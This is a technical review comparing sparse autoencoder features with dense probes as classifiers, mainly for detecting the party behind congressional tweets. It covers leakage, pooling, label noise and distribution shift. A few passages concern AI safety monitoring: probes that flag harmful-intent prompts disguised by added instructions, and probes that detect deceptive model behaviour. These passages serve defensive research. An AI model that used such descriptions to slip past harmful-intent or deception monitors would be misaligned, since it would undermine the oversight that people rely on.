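| 12677 | 28 Democratic | Social justice, abortion and guns |
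| 7612 | 16 from one party, 14 from the other | Angry, high-conflict rhetoric |

The themes for features 27699, 27872 and 12677 come from Tam's *The Neutral Mask*. Feature 9036 has a weight of 2.88 in the logistic regression, so at strength 1 it multiplies the odds that the author is a Republican by e^2.88, or about 18. Feature 19268 has a weight of −2.99, so at the same strength it divides those odds by about 20.

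A split of 30 to 0 is far too lopsided to be luck, even in a dictionary this large, but it describes only a feature's strongest activations. If feature 9036 fires on a few hundred tweets, the top thirty are little guide to the weaker ones and no guide to the many Republican tweets on which it doesn't fire. Tam also doesn't report how many people wrote the thirty tweets. If a single senator had written them all, the split would have to be 30 to 0, because every tweet would come from the same party.

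Feature 7612 fires equally for both parties, so it should not help to tell them apart, yet it ranks in the top ten. Tam attributes its rank to how much its strength varies. It may instead correct for other features. For example, if a feature for Republican attacks also fires weakly on angry Democratic tweets, a negative weight on anger in general would cancel that false evidence and improve the classifier, even though anger alone does not indicate party. If so, someone who reads the features one at a time will misjudge what this one contributes.

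### Recognising the author, the state or the year

Nearly every member of Congress belongs to one party throughout the collection, so a classifier can predict the party by recognising the author. Such a clue is called leakage if it is available in the test but would be missing in real use. The standard protection is to group the folds by author, so that no one's tweets appear in both the training and the test set. Tam mentions no such grouping. If she split the tweets at random, the classifiers had almost certainly trained on other tweets by nearly every author they were tested on. The collection averages 356 tweets for each of the 535 seats in Congress, and a random split would put about 285 of those in the training set for each fold.

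The tweets contain plenty of such clues.

| What a classifier could recognise | Example | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, writes "wk", "cmte" and "ppl" | Hold out all tweets by some members |
| State | "Granite Staters", the people of New Hampshire, whose two senators were both Democrats | Hold out whole states |
| Date | "#BidenBorderCrisis", a Republican slogan in 2021 | Train on earlier years and test on later ones |

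Leakage could affect the comparison between the classifiers as well as their absolute scores. Suppose that both are equally good at judging partisan wording, with an AUC of 0.90 on tweets by strangers. Suppose also that each recognises the author of some share r of the tweets, and that it always orders a pair correctly if the pair includes one of those tweets. Its AUC on a random split is then

1 − (1 − r)² × (1 − 0.90)

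Suppose the dense probe recognises the author of 20% of tweets and the sparse-feature classifier recognises 6%. Their AUCs would be 0.936 and 0.912, close to Tam's results, yet these hypothetical classifiers would do equally well on posts by an unfamiliar author. Author recognition could instead help the sparse-feature classifier more, because an SAE trained on these authors' tweets may have learned features for their habits. In that case, the gap without author recognition would be wider than 2.4 points.

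If Tam split her data by tweet, there is a precedent. *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* includes a party classifier trained on about 246,000 tweets by senators. The only separation was that the 100 tweets per senator used for prediction were excluded from the training and validation data. But that classifier had to place those same senators on a scale, so it didn't need to work on people missing from its training data.

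Topic and date require a different correction. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, cite an older finding that language about national parks predicts party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states. To adjust for such patterns, they take each feature's strength and subtract its average over texts on the same topic or from the same period. They do the same with the label. This leaves differences between authors writing about the same thing at the same time. The paper's method also gives more weight to rare topics.

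To test this, they built pairs of text collections from summaries of bills in Congress, with known differences for an SAE-based method to find. When the relevant topics were scarce in one of the two collections, ordinary feature selection scored 0.23 out of 1, the same as a random baseline. Their adjusted method scored 0.53. This suggests that the features that best separate two groups overall can be the wrong ones for a researcher's question.

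The adjustment cannot remove author recognition. All of a member's tweets have the same party label, so subtracting the member's average would leave nothing to predict. Only grouped folds, which keep all of a member's tweets in the same fold, would help.

The adjustment also fails if a pattern reverses between periods. For example, criticism of the president points to a Democrat when a Republican is in office, and this reverses when a Democrat takes over. Xu and colleagues simulated such a reversal by switching the two groups' topics for bills from after 2011. Only the method that gave each feature a separate weight in each period recovered the differences. Feature 9036 may be tied to its period in the same way, since it responds to attacks on the Biden administration. In posts since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, attacks on the administration over immigration enforcement are more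 likely to come from Democrats. A dense probe trained on the same tweets could also misattribute these attacks to Republicans, but it has no equivalent of feature 9036 to inspect.

Members who change party offer another way to separate the person from the party. If a classifier still assigns a member's speeches to the old party after the switch, it has probably learned to recognise the member. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) uses speeches from 1996 to 2018 to examine whether switching parties affects how members speak, and how coalition and opposition are reflected in speeches. Parties in government may defend the budget in similar terms whatever their ideology, so there too a classifier could respond to whether a party is in government rather than to its politics.

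### Evidence from steering

Tam argues that the probe's direction is more than a statistical artefact of her data, because it changes what the model writes. Using 150 prompts, she pushed the layer-18 activations along the direction while the model generated text. When she pushed them to the left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" by calling the program more equitable and effective, and when she pushed them to the right, it called the program a nightmare for taxpayers. A direction that encoded only senators' abbreviations and home states would be unlikely to have this effect, so the dense probe's direction must encode some real political content.

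But the same experiment suggests that the direction also carries information about speakers. The text about taxpayers came with an invented quotation from Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman from Alabama, and other prompts produced invented statements by Barack Obama and Harry Reid. Tam concludes that the direction encodes who tends to say what, as well as ideology. The model could have learned these associations before she trained the probe, so they do not prove leakage. But they show that politicians' identities and positions are hard to separate in these activations, so a test on unseen authors would be useful.

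The steering results were also uneven. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam steered it, and she does not report how often the stance moved in the expected direction. The experiment is also not evidence for one classifier over the other, because it used only the dense probe's direction.

### No word counts and no error bars

Tam does not compare either classifier with a simple baseline. The usual baseline is a logistic regression on word counts, which needs no language model. *Team QCRI-MIT at SemEval-2019 Task 4* (2019) used this approach to detect hyperpartisan news, meaning articles with a blind or unreasoning allegiance to one side. Its logistic regression combined counts of words and short character sequences with measures such as vocabulary richness. On the congressional tweets, a classifier of this kind could pick up "Granite Staters" and "#BidenBorderCrisis" directly.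 If it scored close to 0.935, the choice between activations and SAE features would matter much less.

The low AUCs in the first few layers are a poor substitute for this baseline. Tam takes them as a sign that those layers capture little beyond surface cues from words, but she used only the last token's activation, which in the earliest layers has had little chance to gather information from the rest of the tweet. Many of the tweets end in a shortened link, so unless she removed the links, the last token is often a fragment of a random string. The AUC of 0.53 at layer 0 is therefore almost no help in estimating how well a count of all the words would do.

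Tam gives no error bars either. If the tweets were independent and evenly divided between the parties, an AUC of 0.935 would have a standard error of about 0.0006, and a gap of 0.024 would be far too large to be chance. But tweets by the same author resemble each other. If each author counted as a single observation, with 250 authors per party, the standard error would be about 0.012, half the size of the gap. The true standard error is somewhere between these two values, and comparing both classifiers on the same tweets reduces the uncertainty about the gap. The gap at layer 18 is probably real for this collection and this model. It is much less certain that the gap would be the same size for another group of politicians, and Tam notes that larger or newer models may encode partisanship differently.

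### The nearest other studies

There seems to be no other direct comparison of SAE features and dense probes for detecting party, slant, hyperpartisan news or propaganda, in the United States or elsewhere. The Austrian and hyperpartisan-news studies classify political text without SAE features. Xu and colleagues use SAE features on congressional text to find describable differences between groups, and they compare their method with other ways of finding such differences. Their SAEs also use embeddings, which represent each document as a single vector, while Tam's use a language model's internal activations.

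Xu and colleagues build on a method by Movva and colleagues, who used SAE features to find concepts that predict partisanship in congressional speeches. *Position*, which shares an author with that work, presents it as a success for SAEs and argues that they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. By that argument, Tam's 2.4-point gap would matter little to a political scientist who wants to learn how the parties' language differs. But leakage is still a problem. The concepts *Position* lists from the speeches include tax cuts for the wealthy and the national debt, but also "North Dakota or its communities" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn". A researcher can recognise the last two as unlikely to be about ideology and discard them, which is harder with the 4,096 unnamed weights of a dense probe.

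## Tests across many classification tasks

Tam's result comes from one model and one collection of tweets. Outside politics, researchers have compared the two kinds of classifier on more than a hundred tasks. The first reports favoured sparse features, but most of that advantage disappeared when later studies used stronger baselines.

### The early results

In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published notes on detecting prompts about biological weapons. They trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features and on raw activations, using machine-written prompts and the middle layers of a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. With max-pooling, the small model's features did about as well as its raw activations on the machine-written test sets, or "perhaps slightly" better. In Sonnet, the pooled features did best on those sets, but raw activations were slightly ahead on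 the human-written set. They call raw activations a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice where performance matters most.

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on extra biology text, which improved the features' results on every test set except the human-written one. Tam gave her features similar help by training her SAEs on congressional tweets.

Bricken and colleagues then trained a classifier on the reconstruction error and added its predictions to the features. Where features had done worse than raw activations, this closed the gap, as expected if the SAE had lost useful information. But the error on its own did about as well as the features or the raw activations, which is harder to explain. They suggest that the L1 penalty shrinks each feature's strength, leaving part of the feature in the error. If so, the error could score well even if the dictionary had missed nothing.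 A TopK SAE like Tam's has no such penalty, so the same experiment on her tweets would be easier to interpret.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, by Gallifant and colleagues, made a stronger claim in 2025. Their classifiers used public SAEs for Gemma models and beat the baselines on several safety-related datasets. They pooled features over all tokens and gave the classifier the whole dictionary. They also binarized the features, setting each to 1 if its strength was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. However, Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the baseline on raw activations used only the last token. Only the sparse-feature classifier could therefore draw on activations from the whole text.

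### A test on 113 tasks

In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse features help in general. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting spam, picking out front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main results use Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, and SAEs from a public collection called Gemma Scope. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation at layer 20, using up to 1,024 examples.

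On raw activations they tried five methods:

- logistic regression, the usual dense probe
- logistic regression on activations compressed by principal component analysis
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees
- a small neural network

On SAE features they used only logistic regression, with k = 16 or k = 128. The baselines used five methods, though plain logistic regression was most often the best.

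They chose the SAEs by trying every one available for that layer. Dictionary size hardly mattered, but SAEs with more features active per token gave better classifiers, so they kept the SAE with the most active features per token at each of three sizes, from 16,000 to a million features. They acknowledge that this choice used test results, a slight leak that would, if anything, favour the SAEs.

Their main comparison is called the "quiver of arrows", after the set of methods a practitioner has to choose from. It has four steps:

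1. Train the five baseline methods and measure each one's AUC on validation data, which are examples held back from training.
2. Pick the method with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on separate test data.
3. Add the sparse-feature classifiers to the candidates and pick again in the same way.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

The result is the gain in test score from having SAEs available, and it can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.92 in validation and 0.91 on the test, while a sparse-feature classifier scores 0.93 and 0.90. A practitioner who chooses by validation score would switch to the sparse features and lose 0.01 on the test.

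With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked a sparse-feature classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Some of those 14 choices were probably luck. Only about 205 of the 1,024 training examples were used for validation, and with that few examples, an AUC near 0.93 has a standard error of almost 0.02. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that this may put SAEs at a disadvantage, because adding candidates creates more chances for a lucky validation score. But the sparse-feature classifiers also did worse in a direct comparison that involved no selection between methods.

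They repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the base version of the model Tam used, with TopK SAEs that had 55 active features per token. The sparse-feature classifiers again gave no statistically significant advantage, though they did well on a few individual tasks.

Tam suspected that 64 active features were too few to represent partisanship at layer 18, but she did not vary the number. For 46 of their tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues list AUCs for SAEs with 68 and with 408 active features per token, always with k = 128. Averaged over those tasks, the last-token AUC is 0.908 with 68 active features and 0.919 with 408, compared with 0.934 for the dense probe. The sixfold increase closed about two-fifths of the gap. Tam's explanation may well be right in part, but more active features would probably not have been enough to match the dense probe.

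Kantamneni and colleagues used only one layer, chosen because the baselines did best there. It is fair to object to this, because a layer where a concept is spread over many features handicaps a k-sparse classifier more than a dense probe. On Tam's tweets, the gap almost disappeared by the last layer, so the choice of layer can matter more than the choice of classifier. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the same 113 tasks but collects features at every layer of its models. It also adds the model's own neurons as a baseline, which Kantamneni and colleagues did not have. Neurons come with the model, so a learned dictionary ought to beat them to justify training it. The paper is mainly about transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate a component of the model instead of rebuilding its activations. According to its subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons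 in disguise".

### Little data, rare positives and wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped sparse-feature classifiers would have an advantage in four harder conditions: scarce data, class imbalance, label noise and distribution shift. A team labeling political posts is likely to meet all four. Under distribution shift, the sparse-feature classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations. The tests of the other three conditions used the same kind of text for training and testing, and each varied the difficulty in steps.

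| Condition | What they varied | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Number of training examples | 2 to 1,024, in 20 steps |
| Class imbalance | Share of positive examples | 5% to 95%, in 19 steps |
| Label noise | Share of training labels flipped at random | 0% to 50%, in 11 steps |

Sparse features brought no meaningful average improvement in test results at any point in any of these ranges, even though the procedure selected a sparse-feature classifier for up to 40 tasks at some settings.

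When data are very scarce, how often validation selected SAE probes is a poor measure of their quality. With four to twelve training examples, Kantamneni and colleagues held out two at a time for validation. An AUC computed from one positive and one negative text can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so many methods tied at a perfect score, and the rule for ties favoured SAEs. In effect, the smallest samples compared sparse features directly with the baselines, and the sparse features still brought no average gain.

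Kantamneni and colleagues used a different comparison for label noise, because flipped labels also corrupt the validation data. They compared logistic regression on raw activations directly with one sparse-feature classifier, which used 128 features from a dictionary of 16,000. The sparse-feature classifier had a higher AUC on a fair number of tasks but a lower average AUC, and it performed poorly as the noise increased.

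These results weaken the argument that a team with a few hundred hand-labeled posts should prefer sparse features. They don't settle it for every task, since an average near zero can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. The imbalance test also goes no lower than 5%. On a social network where one post in a hundred is partisan, a random sample of 500 would contain about five positives. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) covers that situation and reaches the general conclusion in its title. It compares dense probes with k-sparse classifiers that use the same selection rule. It also includes a simpler, untrained method that compares a text's activation with the average positive and average negative activations.

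### The dispute over pooling

Bricken et al. and Gallifant et al. got their favourable results with pooled features, while the tests described so far used only the last token. Kantamneni et al. therefore ran a separate comparison with pooling. They describe a random sample of 60 tasks but list results for 46, and the three percentages they report match wins on 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 tasks.

| Sparse-feature classifier | Baseline | SAE win rate |
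|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of last-token and pooled | Better of last-token and attention-pooled | 8.7% |

The second row looks like good news for SAEs, but it compares a classifier that uses the whole text with one that uses a single token. For a fairer comparison, they built a dense probe that learns which tokens to rely on. It has two weight vectors, q and v, and computes

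score = Σ a_t (v·h_t), where a_t = e^(q·h_t) / Σ_s e^(q·h_s)

Here h_t is the activation of token t, v·h_t is the token's score for the label, and a_t is the token's share of the total weight. The probe outputs the weighted average of these scores. If a long post has one loaded phrase in the middle, training can set q so that the phrase gets most of the weight. More than half of the SAE wins disappeared when the baselines included this attention-pooled probe.

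Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that a weak baseline also explains the earlier result on biology prompts. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled the raw activations one dimension at a time, and a single dimension of an activation may not mean anything, so its maximum may not either. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Kantamneni and colleagues say their table shows that pooling activations this way works poorly, but the table has no column for max-pooled activations. Its only other baseline joins compressed activations from all the tokens. And on the machine-written biology prompts, max-pooling had improved the raw-activation classifier too.

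The final comparison is also uneven, but this time it favors the dense probe, which learned how to weight the tokens, while the SAE features were pooled by a fixed rule, the maximum or the mean. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might help both kinds of classifier. Nobody has yet tested SAE features with learned pooling, so the 8.7% may understate how well they can perform.

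Win rates are a crude measure here because the last-token dense probe already has an AUC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46 tasks, which leaves little room for another method to do better. Averages of the listed AUCs are more informative. The second row below covers the three tasks that consist of tweets, one on hate speech and two on emotions, which are the closest in form to Tam's data. The SAE columns use the SAE with 408 active features per token.

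| Average AUC | Dense, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, max-pooled | Dense, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 46 tasks | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| Three tweet tasks | 0.740 | 0.702 | 0.796 | 0.813 |

Across all the tasks, pooling adds less than a point to either kind of classifier. On tweets, it adds 7 points to the dense probe and 9 to the sparse-feature classifier, narrowing the gap between them from 3.8 points to 1.8. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule. Still, Tam's classifiers used only the last token, so pooling might have improved both and could have changed which one did better. For a team monitoring a social network, how to pool probably matters more than whether to use an SAE.

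Gallifant and colleagues' other changes have been tested less. Kantamneni and colleagues found that binarizing max-pooled features made the results worse, but they used 128 features, whereas Gallifant and colleagues used the entire dictionary. That difference may matter, because on almost every task the AUC rose as k increased, up to the largest value plotted, 512. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing the disagreement to pooling, since both studies pooled. The studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines, so both sets of results could be correct.

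### The tasks closest to politics

Several of the 113 tasks involve politics, and five of these political tasks are among the 46 with listed results. The SAE columns again use 408 active features per token and k = 128.

| What the positive class is | Dense, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, max-pooled | Dense, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from the Trump years | 0.987 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
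| Headlines about Iran | 0.991 | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Historical figures who were politicians | 0.750 | 0.746 | 0.738 | 0.760 |
| People whose occupation in Wikidata is politician | 0.981 | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.954 |
| News articles about politics | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.965 |

None of these tasks measures slant. A headline from 2018 counts as positive in the first row whether it praises or attacks the president, and the last row separates politics from subjects such as technology and entertainment. Two other tasks have names that suggest slant, but neither measures it. One separates Obama-era headlines from others. The other concerns political party, but its data come from Wikidata, so it presumably tests what the model has learned about a person, much as Kim and colleagues' probes relied on what models associate with a senator's name.

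The dense probe scores higher on the last token in all five rows, by 0.022 on average. That is close to the 0.024 gap Tam found at layer 18, although her classifier used all its features and the classifiers here use 128. The similarity suggests that her gap is not specific to partisan text. Across the 25 listed tasks of all kinds where the dense probe scores below 0.99, it leads by 0.025 on average.

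With pooling, neither kind of classifier is consistently better. Max-pooled features match or beat the attention-pooled probe on the two headline tasks and on politics news, but score lower on the two tasks about people. Pooling lowers the score for the Wikidata politicians with both kinds of classifier. If the last token of a prompt that names a person already summarises the model's information about that person, the other tokens may mostly add noise.

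The perfect scores in the first row are somewhat suspicious. Many headlines could have appeared under any president, so their wording alone probably isn't enough to rank them by period without error. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the best single feature for this task, with an AUC of 0.812, was labeled as relating to numerical dates and percentages, and they list it as possibly spurious. The best feature for the Obama years reached 0.782 and apparently responded to strings of numbers. The classifiers may therefore have picked up traces of dates or formatting. Congressional tweets pose a similar risk because they can contain hashtags specific to a particular year.

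### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

In one experiment on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single SAE feature did better than the dense probe in a way that could matter for political labels. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that the feature fired on ungrammatical text, including sentences that the dataset labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go." They had three language models label 1,000 sentences and took the majority vote as correct. By that standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong.

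They then trained three classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the corrected ones. One used only this feature, one used 128 features, and the third was a dense probe, a logistic regression on raw activations. All three had about the same accuracy overall. On the mislabeled sentences alone, the single feature did best and the dense probe did much worse than the other two.

If the overall accuracies are equal and the single feature gets more of the mislabeled sentences right, it must get more of the correctly labeled ones wrong. Suppose both classifiers are 75% accurate. The feature might be right on 60% of the mislabeled quarter of the sentences and 80% of the rest, while the dense probe is right on 30% and 90%, respectively. The standard of correctness also came from language models, and a feature learned from a language model may reflect similar criteria for good grammar.

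The result seems to conflict with the label-noise test, in which sparse features did not help on average. The kind of labeling error may explain the difference. When labels are flipped at random, nothing in a text predicts the flip, and a dense probe with enough data averages the errors out. Real labelers tend to make the same mistakes on the same kinds of sentence, and a dense probe with thousands of weights can learn those mistakes, while a classifier built on one feature cannot.

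If the real target is slant, party labels contain errors of the second kind. The tweet "Happy Festivus" is correctly labeled as a Republican's, but "Republican" is wrong as a label for its slant, and the error recurs every December. A dense probe can learn to associate the greeting with Republicans, while a classifier restricted to features for partisan argument would be unaffected.

But one feature covered a good part of the concept of grammar, with an AUC of 0.76 on the original labels. Partisanship probably has no such feature, since the strongest ones Tam examined respond to particular bundles of issues. A classifier would need many features, and a selection rule that uses party labels can include the one for "Festivus". A team could test this by having readers judge the slant of a few hundred tweets, then comparing the classifiers on those where the readers' judgment and the author's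 party disagree, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for grammar. Finding the labeling errors doesn't require the single grammar feature, since Kantamneni and colleagues also found mislabeled sentences among those that logistic regression on raw activations most confidently classified as ungrammatical.

### Newer SAE designs

Much of the evidence against SAE classifiers comes from SAEs from 2024, so better ones might change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether newer designs do better by comparing eight on Gemma-2-2B, from the original ReLU version of October 2023 to Matryoshka SAEs of December 2024, including TopK, the design Tam used. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant, and results varied much more between tasks than between designs.

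One reason for the slow progress may be that developers mostly judge SAEs by how well they rebuild activations. Delisle and Tan cite results from the SAEBench benchmark in which a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably improve concept detection. They also cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening the activations, which rescales them to vary equally in every direction, improved sparse classifiers but worsened reconstruction. After whitening, a partisan direction that had accounted for only 1% of the variation would count as much as any other in training.

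Delisle and Tan's results show how misleading a reconstruction score can be. Their SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variation in the activations, but nearly all of that variation lay along the dominant direction, which has little to do with content. The SAE missed 33% of the variation outside that direction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut this error by about a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models they tested. A team choosing a public SAE should therefore not rely on its advertised reconstruction score. The team could instead fit a classifier to the SAE's features and compare it with a dense probe on the team's own posts. This problem is less likely to explain Kantamneni and colleagues' main results, because this direction was least dominant in the two Gemma models, out of the ten that Delisle and Tan examined.

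Barin-Pacela and colleagues took the other route, keeping a sparse code but replacing the encoder with their slow solver. In another set of results on eight text-classification datasets, a TopK SAE and raw activations tied with an average score of 92.21, and the solver reached 92.38. The solver beat raw activations on six of the eight datasets, but an average lead of 0.17 points is too small to matter to someone flagging posts. SAE features did not do better than raw activations in any of their tests on real activations.

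SAEs have also had trouble with tasks other than detection. Kantamneni and colleagues cite *AxBench*, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that SAEs are not competitive at steering what a model writes. They also mention cases where SAEs seem to be the best available tool, such as keeping a certain kind of code out of a model's output when few labeled examples exist. They offer two possible explanations for their own results. Current dictionaries may be too inaccurate, and better training should eventually help. Or even a perfect dictionary might give a classifier only a mild advantage, because a dense probe with a reasonable number of examples already finds most of what it needs. They suggest testing these explanations on small models whose true features are known, such as models trained on board games.

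## Tests on text unlike the training data

Tam tested her classifiers on tweets from the collection she had trained them on, and most tasks in the 113-task comparison also used training and test examples from the same source. A team that trains a classifier on congressional tweets and then scores posts by the public needs it to work on text unlike its training data. Sparse features should have their greatest advantage here, because a classifier built from a few of them is less able to fit patterns that hold only in the training data. Two research groups tested this idea outside politics, and in both tests the dense probe generalized better. On political text, Kim and colleagues and a follow-up study measured how well a dense probe's direction generalizes, but neither tested sparse features.

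### What can change in partisan text

Six kinds of change could affect a classifier trained on congressional tweets.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Issue | A dispute that began after the collection ended in February 2023 |
| Author | A plumber instead of a senator |
| Year | A new president, so that attacks on the administration come from the other party |
| Outlet | A news site that the training data lacks |
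| Register | Slang and sarcasm instead of press-office prose |
| Country | Australia, where the Liberal Party is on the right |

These changes can hurt a classifier in two ways. The new text may lack the clues that the classifier relies on, which moves its AUC towards 0.5. Or the clues may still appear but be more common in the other party's texts. If a feature fires on 12% of Republican texts and 2% of Democratic ones, its AUC is 0.55. If the two rates swap after an election, the AUC falls to 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Sparsity does not protect against such a reversal, because the older training data contains no sign of it. Sparsity might help when clues are missing, and the experiments outside politics mostly test that case.

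### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Smith and colleagues designed their experiment to test classifiers on prompts unlike the training data. They trained the classifiers to recognise user prompts with harmful intent, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the first test used another 1,014 from the same sources. The second test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets. Many of these also had added instructions, of kinds absent from the training set, that could make a harmful request look innocent or an innocent one look harmful. A classifier that had learned only the surface appearance of the training prompts would do badly on the second test.

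The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on the ordinary test and 0.999 on the shifted set. Single sparse features did much worse and could not separate even the training prompts. With five or more features, the sparse classifiers came close to the dense probe, and with about 20 they fitted the training set and did nearly perfectly on the ordinary test. They did distinctly worse on the shifted prompts, while the dense probe did not, which was the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

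The selection rule probably did not cause the poor results. Choosing features by the difference of means and choosing them with an L1 penalty on the classifier's weights gave similar results for up to 50 features.

They also suspected that the public SAEs they started with lacked features specific to chat, because those SAEs had been trained on ordinary documents formatted as user prompts rather than on real conversations. Further training on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs from scratch on conversations did no better. Adding the classifier's own prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference. This suggests that Tam's SAEs, which had been trained on the tweets in the test folds, may have benefited from that less than it might seem. But Tam trained hers only on tweets, so the result may not carry over.

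### What the reconstruction leaves out

A sparse-feature classifier could fail under distribution shift because it uses too few features, or because the SAE lost information the classifier needed. To check for the second problem, Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the activation h. This probe can use every direction the decoder reconstructs and lacks only the reconstruction error. They measured how much lower its AUC was than that of a probe trained on h.

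| SAE | AUC lost on training prompts | AUC lost on the ordinary test | AUC lost on shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was 27 times as large on the shifted text as on the ordinary test. A probe on the raw activations misordered about one shifted pair in a thousand, while a probe on the SAE's reconstruction misordered about one in twenty. The SAE had therefore discarded useful information, which was almost undetectable on the ordinary test.

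Redundant clues would explain this pattern. Suppose that congressional tweets reveal party through slogans, references to home states and the arguments themselves, and that an SAE loses part of the direction for arguments. The slogans and state references would nearly make up for that loss on other congressional tweets, but they couldn't on posts by the public that contain neither. Tam's near tie at the last layer, 0.944 against 0.945, is therefore weak evidence that her SAE kept everything a classifier would need on other kinds of text.

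### Caveats, and a change of priorities at DeepMind

The dense probe scored 0.999, so a sparse-feature classifier could hardly have beaten it. A harder task, on which the dense probe loses ten points when the text differs from the training data, would better test whether sparse features remain reliable where dense probes do not.

The dense probe also benefited from the SAEs. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two classes appeared to respond to question marks. The harmless training prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. Smith and colleagues removed several such formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe would presumably have learned them too and done worse on the shifted set. The researchers are not sure they would have noticed the question marks without the SAEs, although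 they think simpler methods could have found them.

The researchers do not claim that their results hold for every kind of difference between training and test text. Their set-up may be noisy, since many changes to how they trained the SAEs had no visible effect. In hindsight, they are also unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar text. But they note that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found dense probes better than sparse-feature classifiers at detecting deceptive behaviour by a model.

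In the same post, Smith and colleagues said their team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for now. They found the result disheartening but would not have changed course because of it alone. Other groups had also reported failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and most of the clear successes came from narrow settings with simple concepts. They reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the alternatives. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

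They still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour and finding faults in datasets, and they want future work to study why SAEs fail instead of improving reconstruction scores. Their short list of promising uses includes generating hypotheses about labeled text, and political scientists have used SAE features this way on congressional speeches. The decision is therefore stronger evidence against using SAEs as detectors than against using them to research partisan language.

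### Eight shifted datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested a wider range of shifts with less data on each. They trained on eight of their ordinary tasks and tested on 300 altered examples per task.

| Tasks | How the test text differed |
|---|---|
| Grammar and logical entailment | More extreme examples, from an existing collection |
| Three tasks on common phrases, such as "living room" | A different language |
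| Three tasks on historical figures: whether the person was male, American or a politician | Altered names, or cartoon characters in place of real people |

As in their label-noise test, the researchers compared logistic regression on raw activations with one sparse-feature classifier. Logistic regression did better overall. With 300 balanced examples, an AUC around 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a small difference on any one dataset is weak evidence, and the overall pattern deserves more weight.

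The choice of SAE may have exaggerated the gap. The test used an SAE with 114 active features per token because descriptions of its features were already available. SAEs with more active features had classified ordinary text better, but the researchers did not report whether one would have done better on the altered text.

In the "living room" task, which is to recognise sentences containing that phrase, one feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. If the feature were either on or off, these AUCs would mean that it fired more often on sentences with the phrase than on those without it, by 98 percentage points in English and 28 in French. Kantamneni and colleagues then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature activated most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

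This feature was a legitimate one for the classifier to use. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", reasonably described what it did in English, and a person reviewing the classifier would have kept it. But the label did not indicate that the feature was specific to English. In political text, a feature labeled "border security" might respond to that phrase but not to a post that says "nobody is minding the gate". A classifier with many features could have others that respond to the post, but one with very few might not.

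Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected that spurious features caused the drop in performance from ordinary to altered text. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant improved performance on two of the three tasks they examined, but the gains were much smaller than the drop. They concluded that the main problem was features that do not carry over to the altered text. They had chosen these three tasks because the sparse-feature classifier did poorly on them, so the "living room" case illustrates one way to fail but gives little evidence of how common it is.

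### The case for transfer, and the baselines behind it

Gallifant and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, claiming that sparse features transfer across languages. Their classifier should be less fragile than a single feature because it uses the whole dictionary, so it can use other features when an English-specific one does not activate.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues' objection to that work's single-token baselines applies here too, since a classifier could beat them through pooling alone. To show that sparse features transfer better, a study would have to pool across tokens for both kinds of classifier and test both on the new language.

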